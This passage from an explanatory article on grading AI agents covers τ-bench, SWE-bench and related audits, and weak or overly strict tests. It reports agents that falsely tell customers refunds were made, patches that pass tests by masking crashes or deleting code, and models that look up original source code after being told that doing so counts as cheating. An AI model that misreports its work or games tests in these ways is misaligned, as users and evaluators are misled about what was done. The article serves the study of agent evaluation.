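# Evaluating the code and action sequences of AI agents

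## What an agent run contains and what can be graded

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. The model reads a request and writes text, as a chatbot does, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. This repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call. People use agents to fix bugs, book flights, answer a shop's customers and operate desktop programs. Evaluating an agent means deciding whether it did the job in a given run.

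A chatbot gives the evaluator only a reply to examine, but an agent leaves more behind. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One turn can include many rounds of model output and tool calls, and the main product is often the code that the agent wrote or edited on the user's machine. Every turn ends with a message, in which the agent may claim to have added a requested file that does not exist.

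An agent's environment is the files, databases, applications and simulated people it acts on. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in two environments that much later work reuses, an artificial shop and an artificial airline. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can access it only through tools, and a second language model plays the customer. Some of the tools are read calls, such as looking up an order, which only return information. Seven of the shop's fifteen tools are write calls, such as returning an item, which change the database.

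Outside a benchmark, it can be harder to tell which tool calls only read and which write. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, has a read-only label, which is off by default, and a destructive label, which is on by default. An unlabelled tool is therefore cautiously treated as one that may change or destroy something. The labels are only hints, so an evaluator who needs to know which calls write has to check what the functions do.

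A task is one problem with its own criteria for success, and a trial is one attempt at it. The agent harness is the software that runs the model in a loop. The evaluation harness sets up the environment, starts the agent, records its steps and grades the result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score for "an agent" always measures the model and its agent harness together.

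### What the agent says, what it did, and what is true afterwards

Anthropic distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome of its run. In its example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The gap is common in some tasks. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs by eight families of models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of these, 1,730 had failed. In the airline and retail tasks, 45 to 48 percent of the failed runs ended with the agent claiming something that had not happened, such as a refund or return that was not in the database. In the telecom tasks the share was 3 percent. This may be because the simulated customer in those tasks also has tools and can check the agent's work, but Advani does not claim a cause, since there was only one such domain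 and 15 such cases. Advani sorted the runs by phrases in the closing message, and human readers agreed with the sorting on 91.5 percent of a sample of 200. Advani calls these runs "false successes", but the benchmark had scored all of them as failures, so they would have misled the customer and not the grader.

An agent can also update the database correctly but give the user wrong information. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a τ-bench run in which the agent moved a traveller to the right flights, used the right payment method and earned full marks, even though it had told the traveller that the second flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 23:00.

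The closing message and the database are not enough to establish what the agent did. A correct refund leaves the same order record whether or not the agent first checked who was asking for it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in their benchmark can break the shop's policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still get full marks.

### A run as states and actions

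Some notation makes the differences easier to keep apart. Call the state of the environment at the start s₀. The agent takes an action a₁, the environment gives back an observation o₁ and moves to a state s₁, and so on until the last action aₙ leaves the final state sₙ. A run x is then

x = (s₀, a₁, o₁, s₁, a₂, o₂, s₂, …, aₙ, oₙ, sₙ)

In τ-bench each database tool is a deterministic function T that takes the current state and a call, and returns the new state and whatever the agent gets to see:

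(sₜ, oₜ) = T(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Cao and colleagues sort an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating. Read calls and messages leave the database unchanged, so sₜ = sₜ₋₁ for both. The randomness comes from the simulated customer. A language model generates its replies, so two trials of the same task can diverge from the first line.

A log normally holds the trajectory part of x, which is the messages, tool calls, arguments and results in order. It usually omits the states, so anyone who wants to grade sₙ has to query the environment before the next trial resets it.

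A grader is a function g from a run to a verdict, with g(x) = 1 for a pass and g(x) = 0 for a fail. (Some graders return a number in between.) A grader can be a program, a model or a person, and it need not use the whole of x. The one in τ-bench uses two pieces, and multiplies two checks that each come out as 0 or 1:

g(x) = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the task's author specified. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain certain strings. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and asks how much each option would save her in case she can have only one. The run passes if the agent's only write to the database returns the bottle and refunds the right credit card, and if its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The number and order of its read calls don't affect the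 result.

Other graders look at the steps in between. Cao and colleagues write the shop's policy as a function of the whole run, which equals 1 only if the agent's actions satisfy the policy at every t. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, make a more basic check of whether each call could execute in the state in which the agent made it, meaning that the tool exists, the arguments fit and any preconditions hold. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 200 multi-step function-calling tasks, with the model following a plan that had not been checked beforehand. It succeeded in 94 percent of the runs, but only 47 percent of the runs were free of invalid calls.

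### False passes, false fails and two kinds of validity

A grader can be wrong about whether a run did the task. We write S(x) = 1 if run x actually did the task and S(x) = 0 if it did not. A false pass is a run with g(x) = 1 and S(x) = 0, and a false fail is a run with g(x) = 0 and S(x) = 1.

Anthropic reports false fails on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, first scored 42 percent on this benchmark. It scored 95 percent after a researcher fixed the grading and some faulty tasks and moved the model to a less restrictive agent harness. Because the harness also changed, the 53-point gain can't all be attributed to the grader, but the first score was useless as a measure of the model.

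Nobody can observe S directly. On a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, the same model found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the task as written. Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer, but an airline might consider the fail correct. Many passes are open to similar doubt. Cao and colleagues examined the τ-bench successes of three models and found that 27 to 78 percent of them, depending on the model and the domain, involved at least one violation, such as a broken rule, an invented fact or an ignored customer request. These are mostly true passes if the task is only to get the booking right, but false passes if the agent must also do it the way the airline prescribes. The grader's error rate therefore has no definite value until someone specifies which task is meant.

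Even a grader that never errs can leave a benchmark worthless, because success may not require the ability that the benchmark's authors set out to measure. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, therefore separate two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the verdict is positive if and only if the agent succeeded. Put together they form a chain:

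ability ⇔ S(x) = 1 ⇔ g(x) = 1

False passes and false fails are mismatches between an agent's success and its grade. Ability and success can also be mismatched, in both directions. Some sites in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of websites, limited how often an agent could send requests, which stopped agents from finishing tasks whatever their ability. The standard example of success without ability is the airline half of τ-bench. Some of its 50 tasks are deliberately impossible, with a customer demanding a change to a non-refundable ticket that the agent should refuse. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns an empty response to everything. It passed 38 percent of the tasks, compared with 35 percent for the best agent in the original paper, which was built on GPT-4o.

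They classify this as a problem of task validity, since the empty agent succeeds without being able to look anything up or interpret the ticket rules. That fits if success means an unchanged database. If success also includes telling the customer no and explaining why, then the empty agent failed and the grader wrongly passed it, which makes the same 38 percent a problem of outcome validity. The results are consistent with both descriptions, but the first suggests making the task harder, while the second suggests using a grader that also checks the messages.

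*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) took public tasks and removed tools that the tasks required. Agents frequently carried on and sometimes produced the correct output anyway. The experimenters checked 100 of these correct outputs by hand, and in 91 of them the agent had gone straight to the final answer without calling any of the required tools. The models may have memorised the answers from their training data. A grader that compares the output with the right answer would correctly mark these outputs as right, but they are not evidence that the agent can use tools.

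Both kinds of flaw occur even in well-made and well-known benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular ones and found problems with outcome validity in seven and with task validity in seven. On SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100 percent without completing any of them.

### One return, five runs

A small invented example contains most of what people disagree about when they grade agents. A customer of an online shop wants to return one item. The agent has these calls:

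- V verifies the customer's identity (read).
- O gets the order (read).
- R returns the item and starts the refund (write).
- M sends the customer a confirmation by email (write).

The shop's one rule is that V comes before R, but the software does not enforce it, so R goes through either way. Real benchmarks work like this too. The policy for the τ-bench shop tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation, but the code that Yao and colleagues print for the exchange tool checks only the order, the items and the payment method, not whether the agent has authenticated anyone.

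The task's author wrote the reference run, V O R M, as a correct solution. Five agents attempt the task.

| Run | Calls, in order | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | V O R M | The agent makes the same calls as the reference run, in the same order. |
| B | O V R M | The agent opens the order first and verifies the customer second. Both come before the return. |
| C | O R V M | The agent refunds the customer and only then checks who the customer is. The check comes back clean. |
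| D | V O R′ U R M | The agent returns the wrong item (R′), undoes that (U), and returns the right one. |
| E | one script | The agent writes a single program that makes all four calls, and runs it once. |

A and B differ only in the order of two read calls, so the environment goes through the same changes in both. C makes the same four calls, but the agent sends the money before it learns whose money it is. In D the order record is wrong for a while. D still passes the test of Rezaeian and colleagues, because R′ was executable even though it returned the wrong thing. The log of E may show one action where the other runs show four or more, and only someone who reads the code or records the calls underneath it can see what happened inside the script. Agents of this kind are common enough to have their own benchmark, AppWorld. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes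 it as a benchmark in which the agent acts by executing Python code over the interfaces of various applications.

All five runs leave the same order record, with the right item returned and the refund under way, and all five customers get their email. Which of the runs should pass?

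## Grading code by running tests, and how wrong code passes

Of the five runs, E is the easiest to examine afterwards because it produced a program, which an evaluator can rerun on a fresh copy of the shop as often as necessary and with other customers. Coding benchmarks mostly work like this. They grade what the code does when it runs and ignore how the agent arrived at it.

Comparing the text of the code with a reference solution would be simpler, but it goes wrong even for tiny programs. Here are three Python functions that are supposed to say whether a year is a leap year. (The % sign gives the remainder of a division.)

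```python
def is_leap_a(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

def is_leap_b(year):
    return year % (400 if year % 100 == 0 else 4) == 0

def is_leap_c(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. Functions A and B give the same answer for every year, although their code looks quite different. C is A with one condition missing, and it gives the wrong answer for 2000. A grader that measured similarity to A would rank C above B.

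### Why no program can check every program

An ideal grader would decide whether the agent's program behaves the same as the reference solution on all inputs, but no algorithm can do this for every program. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if the property depends only on what a program computes and not on how it is written, and if some programs have it and others lack it. Computing the same thing as the reference solution is such a property.

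No checker can always tell whether a program behaves like the reference R, if R produces an answer on at least one input. Suppose such a checker existed. Given any program P, we could write a new program Q that runs P, discards the result, and then does whatever R does. If P eventually stops, Q behaves like R, but if P runs forever, Q never produces an answer and so differs from R. Checking Q would therefore tell us whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide that for every program.

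The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Anyone can prove that A and B agree by considering century years and other years separately. But an agent's change to a large project rarely comes with such a proof, so benchmarks fall back on tests. Each test runs the code on some input and checks the result. If t(p) is 1 when the patched program p passes test t and 0 otherwise, then a suite of n tests is the grader

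g(p) = t₁(p) × t₂(p) × … × tₙ(p)

This is a sample of the program's behaviour. How much a pass is worth depends on which inputs the sample contains.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench is the benchmark that made this kind of grading standard for coding agents. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. For each task, someone had reported a problem (an issue), and a developer had solved it with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the two groups of tests that come with every task. The grading goes like this:

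1. The evaluation harness restores the project to the state it was in before the developer's fix.
2. The agent gets this snapshot and the text of the issue. As Epoch AI, a research group, points out, this is what a maintainer of the project would have had. The agent does not get the tests from the pull request.
3. The agent edits the code, and the harness saves the edits as a patch.
4. The harness applies the patch to the snapshot, together with the developer's changes to the test files.
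5. It runs the fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. They check that the agent solved the problem.
6. It runs the pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after. They check that the agent did not break anything else.

The run passes only if every test in both groups passes.

Suppose the project's leap-year function returns `year % 4 == 0`, and someone reports that it gives the wrong answer for 1900. The fail-to-pass test checks that 1900 is not a leap year, and two pass-to-pass tests check 2023 and 2024. An agent that submits function C passes all three tests. It has fixed 1900 but broken 2000, which the old code got right and no test checks. An agent that just added a line returning False for 1900 would also pass.

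Real suites are bigger, but they have the same weakness because of where they come from. A developer writes the tests in a pull request to check one particular fix, usually their own, and has no reason to anticipate every wrong fix that somebody else might submit. (Such tests can also be too strict and fail correct code, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out.)

SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the pull request changed, although it could easily run the rest of the project's tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) noticed this in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They ran all the developers' tests on 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that OpenAI made by having 93 developers screen out badly specified tasks. Of those patches, 68 (7.8 percent) failed, which lowered the three agents' scores by between 3.8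 and 5.2 percentage points.

### Looking for an input on which two patches differ

Running more of the developers' tests helps only if one of them uses an input that exposes the error. PatchDiff, a tool that Wang and colleagues built, searches for such an input. It first runs the existing tests and records which functions lead to the code that either patch changed. For up to ten of these functions, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes on one patch and fails on the other. It then runs each promising test twenty times on each version, and keeps the test only if it passes every time on one version and fails at least once on the other.

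One of the patches PatchDiff exposed was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) raised an error about nonexistent imaginary coordinates. The developer corrected the check that raised the error, while the agent made the program skip that check whenever evaluation was off. Both patches stop the false error and pass the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff's test creates a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off. The developer's version raises the error, but the agent's version accepts the point.

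PatchDiff found that 29.6 percent of the 877 patches differed in some way from the human patch. A differing patch isn't necessarily wrong, so this figure is not the share of false passes. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51.

In two of the four correct patches, the generated test used an input for which the program has no defined behaviour. In the other two, the difference came from part of the human patch that was unrelated to the issue. In one of the undecided cases, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure object to disk. With the agent's patch, the figure saves, but its canvas (the object that draws it) is missing when the user loads it again. The human patch keeps the canvas. The only change requested in the issue is to stop the crash, so nobody can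 tell from the issue whether the agent's patch is good enough.

From the 22 clear errors, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0 percent of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by 6.4 points on average (their abstract gives 6.2). This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. Counting them all as wrong would give about 31 percent by the same arithmetic, and the true share could be higher still because PatchDiff can miss differences. The range is wide mostly because the issues are underspecified, and better tests alone would not narrow it.

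### Attacking the test suite with wrong patches

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the tests rather than the patches. Its motivating example is a task from the web framework Django, which asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The password goes in an environment variable, which must be a string, so the human patch converts the password to a string first. The original test uses only the password "secret", which is already a string, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

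SWE-ABS strengthens a test suite in two stages. In the first, a language model writes new tests from the issue, the human patch and the existing tests, then loosens any that depend on details of the human patch, such as the wording of an error message. Program analysis finds the lines that the patch affects or depends on within the same function or class. The model then writes more tests for any of those lines that no test has executed yet.

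Executing a line is a weak check, though. The body of the leap-year function is a single line, so a test of any year covers it completely, even though function C is wrong about 2000. In the second stage, a model therefore deliberately writes subtly wrong variants of the human patch that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each variant is relevant to the issue and whether it is actually equivalent to the human patch. The system then adds a test to catch any wrong variant that passes the current suite, and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent one.

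The initial batch of new tests caught at least one previously passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised that only to 198, and the second stage, which added the wrong patches, raised it to 251.

Yu and colleagues then regraded the 30 best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as it stood at the end of 2025. Those agents had 11,041 passing patches between them, and the strengthened tests rejected 2,184, or 19.78 percent. The score of the top-ranked agent fell from 78.80 to 62.20 percent, which put it in fifth place, and the highest score is now 65.40 percent. These are the five agents that had led the ranking:

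| Agent | Original tests | Strengthened tests | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.80% | 62.20% | 1 → 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.40% | 65.40% | 2 → 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.80% | 61.20% | 3 → 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.80% | 63.80% | 4 → 3 |
| ACoder | 76.40% | 61.80% | 5 → 6 |

All 30 agents changed rank. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. So the leaderboard still separated strong agents from weak ones fairly well, but the order near the top, where scores differ by only a couple of points, meant little.

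Yu and colleagues call all the rejected patches incorrect, which is probably too strong. When they inspected the new tests by hand, they found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required something specific to the human patch, and they corrected those tests. Without those tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or about 15 percent. They also have no category for patches that nobody can judge, which was by far the largest category for Wang and colleagues. However, they read 100 of the rejected patches and could assign a cause to nearly all of them. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

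A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. The strengthened tests lowered scores by an average of 16.46 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent had scored only 45.89 percent, compared with 14.56 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Agents have improved a lot since that leaderboard. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page listed Claude Opus 5 first at 97.00 percent, followed by two models at 96.40 and 96.20 percent. Gaps this small are weak evidence that one model is better than another, because the tests let through so many doubtful patches.

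### Security patches that only stop the crash

A security bug report often includes a proof-of-concept input, a file or bit of code that makes the program crash. This gives the benchmark a very easy test: it applies the agent's patch, runs the input again and checks whether the program still crashes. Two studies from autumn 2026 examine how reliable this test is.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. When a call has fifteen or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array, which the component that executes the compiled code then reads. For one kind of assignment, the compiler's threshold was off by one, so it left fifteen arguments unpacked and the program crashed when it tried to read an ordinary value as an array. The developers corrected the threshold, while the agent added a type check where the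 crash happened. With the agent's patch, the original input no longer causes a crash, but a similar assignment to a different type of object still does. If the first argument is an array, the program treats it as the whole list of arguments and silently computes a wrong answer.

To catch patches like this, Shen and colleagues built a benchmark of 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. They moved old bugs into newer versions of the code and rewrote the surrounding lines, so that an agent could not simply reproduce a fix from its training data. A patch must pass three kinds of checks. It must stop the crash for the original input and for variants made by fuzzing, which automatically generates large numbers of altered inputs. On harmless inputs, the patched program must give the same output as a version with a hand-checked reference patch. It must also pass the project's own unit tests.

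Across eleven agents, 83.1 percent of the patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3 percent of the tasks. The best one, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash 97.2 percent of the time and solved 59.2 percent of the tasks. Ranking agents by how often they stopped the crash would also put some in the wrong order. The open-source agent OpenHands stopped more crashes with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3.5 Flash (96.2 percent against 77.9), but solved slightly fewer tasks.

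About half of the Codex patches that stopped the crash but failed the other checks added a guard where the program crashed without fixing the cause. Other agents wrote cruder patches. Buttercup, built for a US government competition in automated security repair, removed an overflow in a network analysis library by deleting the whole block of code that extracts data about encrypted connections.

Shen and colleagues deliberately chose bugs whose cause lies away from the crash, so the 45.3 percent is not an estimate for security bugs in general. The gap between the two figures is still informative. Part of it comes from eighteen Codex patches that failed only the comparison of outputs, and when Shen and colleagues checked these by hand, all eighteen were wrong. The differences PatchDiff found were much harder to judge, probably because there is less room for legitimate disagreement here, where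 a patched program should normally still handle harmless input as intended. Even so, 7.1 percent of the Codex patches that passed every check left the cause of the bug partly in place.

The other study, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026), uses the tests that developers wrote for each fix. It covers 112 bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. In one bug, PHP's `range()` function, which produces a list of values, crashed on the call `range(9.9, [])`. One possible patch raises an error whenever either argument is not a string. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also breaks `range(9.9, '0')`, a valid call that the developers' new test checks.

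Le and colleagues ran three generations of Claude models on the 112 bugs:

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the project's older tests | Passes the developers' new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The older tests barely distinguish the patches. With Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stop the crash fail the developers' new test, down from 44 percent with Sonnet 4.0. Crash test results also depend on things that have little to do with repairing the bug. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the project, it stopped the crash for 92 percent of the 25 C and C++ bugs, up from 72 percent, but passed the new test for only 36 percent, up from 28 percent.

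A patch that fails a developer's test isn't necessarily bad, for the same reason as with the Matplotlib figure. Sometimes the failure only reflects a problem with the harness. In one case, the agent fixed a web framework correctly and also updated a test. The developers had changed the same test file, so the harness could not apply their version on top of the agent's and recorded a failure. Conflicts like this affected up to about 32 percent of the cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the test files before grading.

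### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

In all of these benchmarks, the agent has to guess what the reference solution does in cases that the issue doesn't mention. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) removes the guessing by giving the agent the reference solution as a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with its documentation. The agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way, without internet access but in any programming language and with any design. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg.

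Hidden tests run the agent's program and check what it prints, the exit code it returns and the files it creates. The median task has 770 tests. Another agent wrote them with access to the original source code, and kept adding more to reach lines that were not yet covered. Every test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy program. The second requirement exists because generated tests often check very little. Without quality control, a trivially wrong program passed 18.5 percent of them on average, and automatic checks for weak tests reduced that to 3.7 percent.

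This design resolves much of the ambiguity that Wang and colleagues could not. An agent that is unsure how the program should handle an odd input can try that input on the original. Comparing the programs' text would not work, because only half of the agents' programs were in the same language as the original. Among the more successful programs, the median length was 1,173 lines of code, compared with 3,068 for the originals.

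None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested in May 2026 passed all the tests for any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the tasks. These partial scores are hard to interpret because one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and a feature that many tests check is counted many times. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a remake with 50 tasks, removes duplicated tests to avoid this repeated counting. The tests also don't measure speed or memory use, so a program a thousand times slower than the original could still pass.

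An agent that finds the original source code can pass without rebuilding anything. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the models internet access and told them that looking up the source was cheating. A panel of nine model judges flagged cheating in 20 to 36 percent of the tasks for the three strongest models in that experiment. Because the judges disagreed with one another on 40 to 57 percent of the tasks, the benchmark blocks internet access. Bug-fixing benchmarks also need to stop agents from finding fixes in a project's version history. Le and colleagues watched an agent do what a sensible developer would also have done, which was to search that history for an earlier fix and copy it almost line for line.

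### Would a maintainer accept it?

Code that works correctly can still be unacceptable because it duplicates a function the project already has, or is so convoluted that nobody wants to maintain it. In an open-source project, the maintainers make this judgment when they decide whether to merge a pull request into the main version or reject it.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench tasks. The maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the patches that had passed the tests. As a baseline, they also reviewed the original human patches, which pass the tests by construction. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they approved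 only 68 percent of those.

Maintainers are noisy graders too, since they rejected almost a third of the patches that the projects had accepted. METR adjusts for this by dividing the agents' merge rates by 68 percent, so an agent whose patches the maintainers would merge 34 percent of the time gets a score of 50. After the adjustment, agents' scores are still only about half of what their test results suggest.

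The reasons for rejection include poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to do the main job, according to daily.dev's summary of the study. Tests could in principle detect all of these except poor code quality. The other two are false passes of the kind that PatchDiff and SWE-ABS look for, so the METR result is partly another measurement of weak tests. The patches are also fairly old, since the agents date from between mid-2024 and late 2025, according to METR's own summary, reprinted in PulseAugur's *AI code generation benchmarks may overestimate real-world usefulness*. METR does not claim that agents cannot pass such a review, and thinks better prompting would probably help.

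Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to build the maintainer's judgement into the benchmark. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails any of them scores 0. A solution that meets all the blocking criteria gets a weighted score over the rubric items. Several criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the prompt mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should fix both.

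In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in which agents look good and how far from solved the problem appears. The scores also depend heavily on which criteria the developers made blocking. Version 2.0 has 43 percent more blocking criteria per task than the previous version, on which Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 percent.

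Cognition did not treat the maintainers' past decisions as the standard either. In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project had proposed or merged, and the reviews often found edge cases that the original changes had missed. In one project, an auditing agent found a security hole in the maintainers' version.

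## Hidden tests that reject correct code

Tests that a developer wrote for one fix can also fail code that works. Suppose the developer who repaired the leap-year function for 1900 moved the century rule into a new helper called `is_common_century` and wrote a test that calls it directly. The test is reasonable for the project, where the helper exists. But if an agent working only from the bug report writes function A, which is correct for every year, its code fails the test because it doesn't include that helper.

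OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a case from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user complained that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws class diagrams, ignored type hints. For a parameter declared as `a: str = None`, the user wanted to see something like `a : String` in the diagram. The developers solved this with a new function, `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name. That name does not appear in the issue. If an agent's code reads the type hints correctly but doesn't define `get_annotation`, the test file fails to load with an import error, so none of its tests run.

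In other tasks, the tests check behaviour that nobody asked the agent for. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, the results of `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, since 0⁵ and 17² both leave remainder 0. The pull request that fixed this also closed two other issues with the function and made it work when p is not prime. The benchmark's task description contains only the issue about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw that models often add the zero correctly and then fail the tests for the other issues.

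### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified partly to get rid of such tasks. In February 2026 it audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found material flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, as in the pylint case. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked functionality missing from the description, as in the SymPy case. The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous problems.

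The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 audited tasks. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. The true share of the benchmark could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks and o3 may have passed some overly strict tests by making the same choices as the developers. But it is very unlikely to be near 59 percent, because tasks with broken tests will be concentrated among those that a good model keeps failing.

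OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and then audited that too. Frontier models had gone from 23.3 to 80.3 percent on its 731 public tasks in eight months. OpenAI first ran an automated filter over the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, which picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Two separate reviews then examined those 286:

- In the first review, agents built on Codex inspected each project, ran its tests and looked at how models had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the 731.
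- In the second review, five software engineers examined each task, and formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the human patch before they saw any of the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1 percent.

These percentages do refer to the whole public benchmark, but they count every task that the filter missed as sound.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types. Overly strict tests enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer. Low-coverage tests let incomplete fixes pass, and misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. In one task with a misleading prompt, the agent has to convert a table of contents to text. The prompt specifies the spacing exactly and gives examples with one leading space, but the tests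 require two.

The roughly 30 percent that OpenAI settled on includes low-coverage tests, which produce false passes, so it is not a rate of false fails. Low coverage was the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1 percent according to the agent review.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, five months after making it. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) complains that OpenAI published the finding but not its labels for the individual tasks. Without those labels, nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the tasks that OpenAI considers sound. He wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements its tests assume.

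### What an agent can learn from nearby code

Real bug reports are vague too, and a good developer fills in the gaps by reading the project, so a vague issue doesn't necessarily make a hidden test unfair. If all the similar functions in a file raise the same type of error, an agent that invents a new one has done a worse job, even if the issue doesn't say which error to raise. OpenAI accepts this, and it gave the investigator agents access to each project so that they could distinguish ambiguity that nearby code resolves from requirements that no one could have worked out.

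This defence covers some strict tests, but in other tasks an agent that follows the nearby code fails the test. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task in which a form's date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly the string "0-0-0". For other invalid dates, the field returns whatever the user submitted, so an agent that follows this pattern stops the crash but fails the test. In another Django task, the test requires a length limit to be stored as the integer 255, although Django's own text field stores it as a string and the resulting web page is identical either way.

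Code that follows the issue can also fail the hidden test. According to one pylint issue, the program should stop storing data in a hidden folder in the user's home directory and follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. The hidden test requires the cache directory instead. None of the 30 leading agents that Aggarwal and Hu examined solved this task, and at least one had used the folder named in the issue.

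### Checking whether the rejected code was right

Proving that a test is too strict is harder than proving that it is too weak. A single wrong patch that passes shows that a test is too weak, but a patch that fails may itself be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu therefore look for overly strict tests in two steps.

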